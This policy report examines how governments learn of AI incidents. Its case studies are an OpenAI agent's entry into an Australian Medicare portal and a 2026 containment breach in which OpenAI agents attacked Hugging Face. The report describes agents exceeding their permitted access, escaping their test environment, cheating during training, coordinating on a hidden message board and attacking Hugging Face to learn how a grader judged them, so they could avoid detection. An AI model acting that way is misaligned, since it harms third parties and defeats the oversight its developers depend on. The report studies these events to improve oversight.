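# What reporting can and cannot tell governments about AI developers in a crisis

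## What a government needs to know, and how it can find out

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most advanced AI models, which are capable enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave after release, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI. They hold nearly all of the information about models they have not released. A government that wants to know what these models can do, or have already done, therefore depends largely on what the companies choose or are required to report.

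Governments' dependence on AI developers for information shows most in a crisis. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed an Australian agency about a weakness that one of its AI agents had used to enter a Medicare data portal almost twelve weeks earlier. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts the incident from documents tabled in parliament.

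An official who receives such news may have to warn other possible victims, restrict the model (cut off its internet access, say, or withdraw it from some users), or order the developer to halt a training run. Each decision depends on different facts. To warn others, the official must know what happened and who else is exposed. To restrict a model, the official must know which model acted and whether the company runs others like it. A halt is urgent only if the activity is continuing, and it works only if the developer has built a way to do it. Under US federal guidance of October 2026, developers should build mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports. A halt that wiped everything would destroy the government's evidence, and the same guidance says developers should preserve the model and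 its environment as far as an investigation needs, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Officials need answers to four questions: what happened, whether it continues, which models exist inside the company, and who else is exposed. The third is probably the hardest to answer from outside. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that none of these sources exist for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within the company before or without public release. Internal versions can also be riskier. Some comply with any request, because researchers find a model without refusals more useful, and some can change the company's code or launch training runs. They also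 keep changing. The paper gives the example of a model that its developer assesses in January and then retrains a little every day through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what an inventory of internal models should contain. It would cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, with details specific enough to check, such as how each internal model relates to the public ones, how long it runs without human steering (seconds, hours, days), and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The public would see summaries, while regulators or trusted outsiders would see the sensitive parts. The paper also counts a publicly available model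 as internal if staff use it for privileged work such as AI research, whereas Kwon and Casper include only systems that stay exclusively inside the company. Under their narrower definition, a model could drop off the inventory on the day of its release even if it was still writing the company's training code.

### Seven channels

A reporting channel is a regular route by which information about a developer reaches a government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives reporting three goals: to make everyone involved aware of new risks, to push developers towards safer practices, and to give policymakers enough visibility to respond. Reporting can achieve the first two even if it works slowly. For example, a developer that expects to disclose its test results may behave better even if the official who receives them is months behind in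 reading them. In a crisis only the third goal matters, and reporting can achieve it only if the information arrives in time for policymakers to respond.

The table lists the main channels. Its deadlines come from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers signed in 2025, as Kwon and Casper describe them.

| Channel | Who speaks | What starts the report | How fast it comes |
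|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | The developer | An event that meets the legal trigger | 15 days under SB 53, 72 hours under RAISE; 24 hours under both if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Periodic summary | The developer | The calendar | Every three months, on risks from internal use |
| Published report | The developer | The release of a new model, or the company's own choice | By the time of release; no date for a model that stays inside |
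| Answer to an official request | The developer | A question from an official who knows what to ask, and whom | After the question, by whatever date the request or the statute sets |
| Inspection | Officials or outside auditors | A schedule, a suspicion or a permanent posting | At once where inspectors sit on site, as at US nuclear plants; neither state law provides for independent checks |
| Employee's tip | An insider | The insider recognises a danger and accepts the risk to a career | Anything from hours to never |
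| Victim's or third party's discovery | The injured party, a researcher, a journalist | Traces outside the company | After the traces appear; never if there are none |

The developer supplies the information in the first four rows, and the government mostly has to take its word for it. Kwon and Casper note that the quarterly summaries do not include the test data behind them. A government can get much more detail by requesting it. A 2025 federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the model itself, but an official cannot demand material on a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

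The last two rows do not depend on the company's willingness to speak. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further breakouts, some only after independent researchers had found them. This supports keeping several channels open, as does the experience of older industries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and concluded that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports are each inadequate alone. In healthcare, for instance, reliance on voluntary reports meant that some incidents went unreported and the remaining data was hard to compare. CSET proposes combining all three and adding an independent agency to investigate the causes of serious incidents.

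For the design of any single channel the most useful guide is a study by Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, who compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries along seven dimensions. One of those systems, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, can illustrate all seven:

- **Policy goal:** learning from mistakes. The alternative is accountability, which means penalties or forced corrections for past harm.
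- **Actors:** people who work in aviation report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.
- **Type of incident:** safety. Other systems collect violations of rights or breaches of security.
- **Level of risk materialisation**, or how close the event came to harm: the system takes near misses, events that caused no harm but could have.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary. The law could instead make reports mandatory.
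- **Anonymity:** NASA removes the reporter's identity before it passes anything on.
- **Post-reporting actions:** NASA shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. A version with accountability as its goal, a state authority as the recipient and a legal duty to report would look much like the incident notices of SB 53 and RAISE. Wei and Heim doubt that one system can serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine silences the people whose reports a learning system needs. They also doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI, where competition makes firms secretive and labour unions, which helped run some of the aviation programmes, hardly exist. When US railways copied the aviation model, 23 of about 800 companies joined.

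Wei and Heim leave crisis response and whistleblowing out of their study. To assess reporting in a crisis, one has to follow information about a single event through the reporting channel and see where it is delayed or stopped.

### The reporting chain

An event must pass through several steps, called the reporting chain, before it can inform a decision. First, someone at the developer detects the event. Someone then checks it against the trigger, the rule that sets which events the company must report, and judges it reportable. The company sends the report, and an official reads it and gets it to someone who can act in time.

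Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer detects half of all dangerous events, that its staff judge 0.4 of those reportable, that the company sends 0.9 of the reports it owes, and that officials read and pass on 0.8 of them in time. Each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded, so the chances multiply:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.144$$

News of about one event in seven reaches someone who can act on it, even though the company honestly reports 90 per cent of what it knows it must report.

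The example also shows which link is most worth improving. Perfect honesty at the sending step would raise the overall chance only to 0.16, and perfect reading by officials to 0.18. Perfect detection would double it to 0.288, and perfect judgement about what is reportable would raise it to 0.36. In general, if $P$ is the product and $p_i$ is the chance at one link, a small improvement $d$ at that link adds $dP/p_i$, which is largest where $p_i$ is smallest. The weakest link is therefore the one to improve, unless improving it is much more expensive than improving the others. Here it may be inexpensive, since it involves rewriting a vague trigger, while better detection needs software, logs and staff.

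Evidence from older industries suggests that reporting rules are weak where companies must judge what counts as reportable. Wei and Heim recount how car manufacturers exploited unclear US rules on defect documents by denying that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for a fault it had denied. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari's study of state laws on data breaches. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then kept quiet even when thieves had taken the key too. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

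However, changing one link can change another. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the example, suppose a stricter rule raises the chance that staff judge an event reportable from 0.4 to 0.6. The total then rises from 0.144 to 0.216. If the company responds by looking less hard, so that the chance of detection falls from one half to one third, the total returns to 0.144. Any further fall leaves the government worse informed than before it tightened the rule.

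Near misses are very informative because there are so many of them. One healthcare estimate cited by Wei and Heim puts them at up to 300 for every harmful event. But a reporting trigger that covers all of them could produce so many reports that officials struggle to find the urgent one.

Every step in reporting takes time, and press accounts tend to merge two delays that have different causes. The delay before detection runs from the event until the developer knows of it, and the delay before notice runs from then until the developer tells the government. CNA's remark that firms disclosed breakouts "weeks or months" late does not separate the two, but the tabled documents in the Medicare case do. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened, and the company sent its email at least 29 days after that.

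A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an event can shorten only the second delay, from discovery to report. A company could meet a 72-hour rule and still report an intrusion two months after it happened. Shortening the first delay, from the event to its discovery, takes technical work, such as planting the canaries that the federal guidance suggests, which are markers that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its permitted bounds. The government can't tell the two delays apart unless it knows when the developer discovered the event, which is a good reason for the reporting form to ask for that date.

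### When hiding an event pays

The chain so far treats a missing report as bad luck. It can also be a choice. Let $b$ be the benefit of hiding an event to the person who decides, $q$ the chance that the government discovers it anyway, and $s$ the penalty that this person then bears. Compared with reporting, silence brings $b$ and costs $s$ with probability $q$, so the developer gains by hiding the event when

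$$b > q \times s.$$

(This assumes that the benefit survives discovery. If discovery wipes it out, the left side shrinks to $(1-q)b$ and hiding pays less often.)

Kolt and colleagues list what goes into $b$: exposure of trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear of being the only company that reports when its rivals do not. Suppose these are together worth $2 million and the penalty is $10 million. The company then gains by hiding an event if the chance of discovery, $q$, is below 20 per cent. If the agent has broken into someone else's server, and the owner keeps good logs, $q$ may well be higher than that. For an event entirely inside the company it might be 1 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting the better choice. Kwon and Casper's point about invisible internal models therefore matters for companies' honesty as well as governments'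 ignorance, because where no outsider can see anything, $q$ is close to zero and almost no fine is large enough. Tips and inspections are useful even when they turn up nothing, since the possibility of them raises $q$ for every event.

The penalty also has to affect the person who withheld the information. A fine that shareholders pay may have little effect on the manager who kept quiet, and if the state owns the enterprise, the fine may only move public money from one account to another.

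American policy in the autumn of 2026 affected both sides of the inequality. In October a White House task force called the reporting of incidents a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the account it relayed named neither a way to check compliance nor a sanction, so $s$ can only be guessed. In November the same task force asked agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months so that AI companies would report more, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed an anonymous official's account to Bloomberg. This would lower $b$, but CNA's account of the meeting, based on a government statement, mentions such protection only for operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether AI developers would benefit.

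The inequality applies only to events that the developer knows about. A manager who doesn't want to decide whether to report a problem can avoid looking for one, and failing to look is much harder to punish than concealing a known event.

### Short reports, long reports and the people who read them

Reports differ in detail as well as speed. A simple report is a single number or a short notice with few fields, quick to send and easy to compare with others. A detailed report gives a timeline, causes, logs or test results, and takes expertise to write and read. A simple report may be enough to warn possible victims that a particular model entered their systems on a particular date. Officials deciding whether to restrict the model usually need more, because they have to know why the agent acted as it did and whether other models share the cause. Outside experts also need detail to check a company's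 claims. For example, they need the logs to verify that an incident has been contained.

For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a first notice shortly after discovery and later amend it with what its investigation finds.

How well reporting works depends on the government body that receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues say this body must keep reports secure, understand them, have the authority and resources to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They say governments have yet to develop this combination of abilities. Monitoring quality is the chance that a government learns of a dangerous event or capability in time to act, given the staff it has to read reports. In the example with a single channel, this chance is 0.144. Adding a second, fully independent channel that catches one event in ten, such as tips from employees, would raise it to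 about 0.23. The true gain is likely to be smaller, since employees often miss the same events that the company fails to detect. A model that could help to build a weapon but has not yet done so produces no incident to report, so the government will learn of this capability only through summaries, published tests, inspections or someone inside the company.

Whatever the reporting rules require, a government can use only the reports its staff have time to read. For example, an office might have 400 working hours a month and 200 incidents to deal with. If a simple notice takes half an hour to read and a detailed report takes ten hours, the office can read all 200 notices in 100 hours and spend the other 300 on 30 detailed reports. If it requires a detailed report on every incident from the start, it can read only 40 of them. The first notice therefore needs the few fields that help an official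 choose which 30 incidents to examine in detail: which model acted, whether the activity continues, whose systems it involved, and when the developer first knew.

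## OpenAI's late notice to Australia about the Medicare portal

OpenAI's email to Australia in September 2026 was a first notice of this kind, and it came late and lacked most of those fields. It concerned the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The site is operated by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The harm was small; ministers said the agent had reached no personal information. The case is useful mainly because Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Readers can use them to date nearly every step by which news of the event reached the Prime Minister's office.

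### Where the time went

According to Information Age's account of the documents, the agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Australian eastern time. (It was still 18 June in the United States, and most press reports give that date.) The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of a public one, and its task was to research medical spending. OpenAI began reviewing billions of test and training runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security staff found the portal intrusion during that review and had recorded it by Wednesday 12 August.

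OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, in what the agency calls a daily sweep of the inbox. They started to check the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident around 19 September, nine days after the email.

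| Link of the chain | From | To | Delay | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, and Services Australia by watching its own server |
| Judging reportable and sending | 12 August at the latest | 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Reading | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
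| Checking the claim | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Passing it to the centre of government | 15 September | About 19 September | About 4 days | Services Australia |

The chain took about 92 days in all, and 83 of them had gone by before OpenAI pressed send.

Australia was partly responsible for the first delay. No government agency noticed the intruder on a government server, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would look into why, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, Information Age reports. This is worrying for anyone who relies on victims to keep developers honest. The chance of discovery was probably close to zero here, though it should be fairly high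 when an agent breaks into someone else's system. The portal was an old system that the government had not yet moved to its better-protected data platform, and there must be many like it.

OpenAI reported the breach although no rule obliged it to. It may have had little choice, because the Hugging Face affair had already drawn public attention to its agents' behaviour. The company has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. A developer that had not recently been through a scandal might not report a similar breach.

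The second delay, of at least 29 days, covers two steps that the documents do not separate: deciding that the event was reportable and sending the report. OpenAI had no set trigger for reporting. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI complained in a statement about another incident that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for AI systems taking actions that nobody intended. Kwon told the committee that the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary notices. Europe did have a standard, under which providers of the most capable models have 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the gravest, according to Fortune (2026). The Medicare breach might not have counted as serious there, but OpenAI took almost twice the 15-day limit.

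OpenAI also had a much better channel than the inbox. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia. The security team had recorded the breach at least 20 days earlier. Altman either knew about it and chose not to mention it, or had not been told. If he had not been told, a reporting rule would have to cover the people at OpenAI who do know about a breach.

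The government's nine days are a small share of the total, but they are hard to excuse. A sweep made at the same hour every day would leave no message unread for more than 24 hours, and this one waited 35.5. Then came a weekend. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but its analysts joined the checking only on Monday night. (The agency had at least become easier to reach. During the Covid pandemic it had no programme for receiving reports of flaws in its digital vaccination certificates and no plans for one, as ZDNet's *Services Australia brushes off vulnerability concerns in COVID-19 digital certificates* recounts.)

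The last four days matter most, because by then the agency knew the flaw was real. The email had served its technical purpose, since staff were already securing the portal on Monday 14 September. The news therefore took about four days to reach people who could repair a server and nine to reach those who could question OpenAI about its model. Even later, it did not reach everyone it concerned. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

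The government's handling time will matter more as companies report faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which Kwon said had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If a notice took two days to arrive and the government took the same nine days to read, check and forward it, the government would be responsible for 9 of the 11 days, or about 82 per cent. Staff who sort an inbox can prevent this with little effort by forwarding any message from an AI developer about its own model to the AI Safety Institute at once and checking the technical claim afterwards.

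### An email about a vulnerability

In its email, OpenAI presented the incident as a flaw in the agency's software. The email opened with notice of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. OpenAI said that one of its models had run instructions on the server, read some internal files and settings, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access. OpenAI recommended that the responsible team investigate the vulnerability and offered a briefing with evidence.

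An attentive official could have recognised an AI incident from this email. The sender was OpenAI, and the subject of the key sentence was an OpenAI model. Gallagher later described the email as notice to the government that an AI agent had got behind the public portal. But almost everything else about it resembled the routine tips that the inbox exists to receive. Security researchers often probe a website, leave a harmless file as proof and ask the owner to fix the hole. In the passages that Information Age and TechRadar quote, OpenAI did not explain that nobody had told the model to break in, or that it had done so after the site refused its requests. Someone sorting tips could easily have supposed that OpenAI's staff had been testing the site on purpose. On 14 September the agency's chief information security officer was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

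An expert at the AI Safety Institute would probably have recognized within a minute what the email was about. OpenAI sent it to other people instead, and its wording gave them little reason to forward it.

The quoted passages also do badly on the four fields an official needs to sort incidents. OpenAI identified the model that acted only as "an OpenAI model". The company reported no lasting access to this server, which leaves open whether the same model was still visiting others. It named one victim, though its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites. The passages do not give the date OpenAI first knew. OpenAI could have supplied all this, or said that it did not yet know, in four more sentences.

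Kwon explained that staff had seen a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This is consistent with the choice of inbox, but less so with Guardian Australia's finding, relayed by Antena 3, that OpenAI's legal and security teams had both used AI to word parts of the email. The lawyers may only have checked it, but their involvement suggests that someone thought more was at stake than a bug. Calling the event a vulnerability also implies that the website's owner should make the repair and is partly to blame. No published evidence shows that OpenAI intended this. If a standard form had a box for "our model did this without instructions", the company's intent in wording the notice would not matter.

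### Early and partial, or late and complete

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. A spokesperson had earlier attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon said the company had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. It now intends to notify those affected immediately and update them regularly, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

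Waiting is not always wrong, because early warnings are more often mistaken and each one takes up somebody's time. Suppose that a developer has found signs of an intrusion, and let $r$ be the chance that it is real. Let $h$ be the expected harm for each day that the victim does not know, $L$ the number of days the developer would spend making sure, and $c$ the cost to the victim of chasing a false alarm. If waiting would weed out every false alarm, early notice is better when

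$$r \times h \times L > (1-r) \times c.$$

In an invented example, a false alarm costs $20,000 in staff time and the delay is 29 days. If each day of delay costs $5,000, the developer should send the warning as soon as the chance that the problem is real exceeds about 12 per cent. If each day costs only $100, the threshold rises to 87 per cent, and it makes sense to check first. Public evidence on the cost of false alarms about AI agents is lacking, so nobody can yet estimate $c$ with much confidence.

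It hardly matters for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so $r$ was already close to one and the right-hand side close to zero. The company still had to establish how far the agent had gone, but waiting to find that out is much harder to justify, for two reasons.

The victim often knows more about its own system than the developer does. The most alarming possibility was that the agent had read patients' records, but ITPro notes that the portal held no individual data. Services Australia could have told OpenAI this on the first day, and a phone call might have settled the question without OpenAI having to check its own logs.

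Waiting also did not produce a complete account, so the choice on 12 August was between sending a partial notice then and sending one later. After 29 days of investigation, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email. Gallagher said the government was still not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later, Albanese made the breach public. Marles said at the time that the agents' contacts with three other websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But in its apology of 29 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key connected to a Victorian health reporting system and had used it to retrieve configuration information. It later disclosed another case at the New South Wales parks service.

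Speed may matter even more than the inequality implies. According to HeadTopics, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If so, most of the harm comes on the first day, and leaving a notice unread in an inbox for a day and a half can do as much harm as a month's delay at OpenAI. But Burke was speaking of vulnerabilities in general, and a flaw that one agent found by chance may stay unknown to criminals for longer.

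Early notice also makes more work for the recipient, who gets a short warning followed by corrections and benefits only if someone reads them. Wei and Heim suggest a quick first notice with later amendments, which would have suited the Medicare case well. Services Australia would also have had to connect each update to the first email and know which of its staff, or which other agency, was tracking them.

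### What Australia plans to require

OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, added that his company would already notify Australian authorities within days or sooner. On 12 October, the committee wrote to Albanese and proposed a more intrusive measure, in which the government would place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert inside OpenAI might have seen the internal record of 12 August and told the Australian government that week.

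On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from its rapid review and accepted all of them, but it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them. Australia's "Limited Use" rules already provide such protection by restricting what government agencies may do with a company's account of a cyber incident. Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law, including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

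None of this yet requires companies to report anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would prescribe a proper way to notify the government, though it is unclear how soon companies would have to do so. He also announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to bring its AI legislation, including the mandatory protections, to parliament in 2027.

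Judging by the Medicare timeline, a prescribed way to notify may help more than the deadline. It would keep the next report from going to a public tip box, and a form could require the developer to declare that a model acted without instructions. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only OpenAI's 29 days. It would not have applied to Services Australia, although HeadTopics reports that changes to agencies' cybersecurity reporting are also planned.

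The recommendations may also conflict. A penalty for late reporting discourages silence, but an offence of failing to prevent harm gives a company a new reason to keep quiet, because reporting an incident may give prosecutors evidence against it. The protection for timely reporters would have to cover that offence, at least in part, or the law could reduce the number of reports. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. That would penalise the person who decides whether to report, but that person would also have the most to lose from reporting honestly.

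The scope of the reporting requirement is also undecided. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained some misaligned behaviour and every instance had to be reported, each billion runs would yield 1,000 reports, most of them trivial, sent to a regulator that does not exist yet. Lawmakers will need a threshold that includes an agent entering a government server but excludes one that ignores a formatting instruction. It's not certain that the Medicare breach itself would be covered. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws.

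## The Hugging Face break-in and what outside investigators added

Unlike Services Australia, which never noticed the agent on its server, Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It shut the agents out on the third day and told the public and law enforcement about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of the attack, so readers can compare how much each could learn and how long it took.

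### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running the agents through a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could break into software. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Both ran without some of the safeguards that public models have, in an environment OpenAI had tried to close off from the internet.

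OpenAI lists several early signs of trouble in the technical report it published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal server, responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

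So OpenAI had detected part of the problem before the attack. The failure came at the next step, when someone has to judge that an event matters. OpenAI handled the July takeover largely as a flaw in a supplier's software, much as it later presented the Medicare intrusion as a flaw in a website. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages.

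On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it had informed law enforcement and did not know which model the attacker had used.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to start shutting down ExploitGym within six hours. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from that conversation that it was responsible.

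OpenAI and Hugging Face had each held part of the evidence for days. A government office with reports from both might have matched them sooner, but the FBI, the only agency named in press accounts, had at most Hugging Face's evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted the company.

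### When governments learned

By 16 July, law enforcement therefore knew of an attack but not who was behind it. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, which does not give the date or identify who briefed him.

Members of Congress relied on public information. On 31 July the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee cited OpenAI's blog and news reports in a letter asking the company for a briefing (House Homeland Security Democrats, 2026). On 10 August Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's reply named no agency. OpenAI's technical report doesn't name one either, although it describes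 contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and other companies. OpenAI may have briefed officials privately, but none of these documents records OpenAI notifying a government before its public post.

Neither company mentions a legal duty to tell a government. Whether California's SB 53 covered the event depends on its definition of a critical safety incident. Under any such law, the choice of trigger would have mattered more than the length of the deadline. If the trigger is an attack on an outsider, OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, and a notice on the day of its public post would have met both a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline. If the trigger is an agent taking control of a system it had no permission to touch, OpenAI had the evidence on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline would have required a notice by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face, while a 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI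 wait until 20 July.

Three days is not much time, given that Services Australia took nine days to get a notice to anyone who could question OpenAI about its model. But an official who called OpenAI on 8 July and asked why the tests were running again might have prevented the attack.

OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter deadline for internal alerts, aiming to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Its published plan sets no deadline for telling a government.

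### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face followed its first disclosure with a technical timeline on 29 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline as saying that the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. A government agency that asks for raw logs would run into the same filters when analysing them, so it needs a suitable model ready before the logs arrive.

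OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, the same day that Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

| Account | What its authors could see | What it alone established | What its authors could not check |
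|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 and 29 July | Its own systems and about 17,600 of the attacker's actions | What the victim itself found on its systems, including that its public models were intact | Whose agents they were (on 16 July) and why they came |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its own logs, training records and staff | The alerts of June and July, the growth of cheating during training, and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own servers | Hugging Face's records, except through Hugging Face |
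| METR and Redwood, 26 August | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers | How many agents took part, how they organised themselves, and a second reading of their motive | Most events before 7 July or after 13 July, OpenAI's safeguards, and its handling of the alerts |

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and about 700 that joined the attack. Early press reports had described a single rogue agent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in quickly, even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as out of scope. A single rogue agent might be a fluke, but when this many join in, the cause probably lies in the models and the way OpenAI trained them, and the same behaviour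 could reappear wherever the company runs them.

The accounts disagree about the motive. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) said the models wanted to obtain the test solutions from Hugging Face, and its August report still describes an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task within hours of finding one another. Their remaining problem was that they expected the automated grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. (OpenAI had not in fact switched on any such check, so the answers they already had would probably have passed.)

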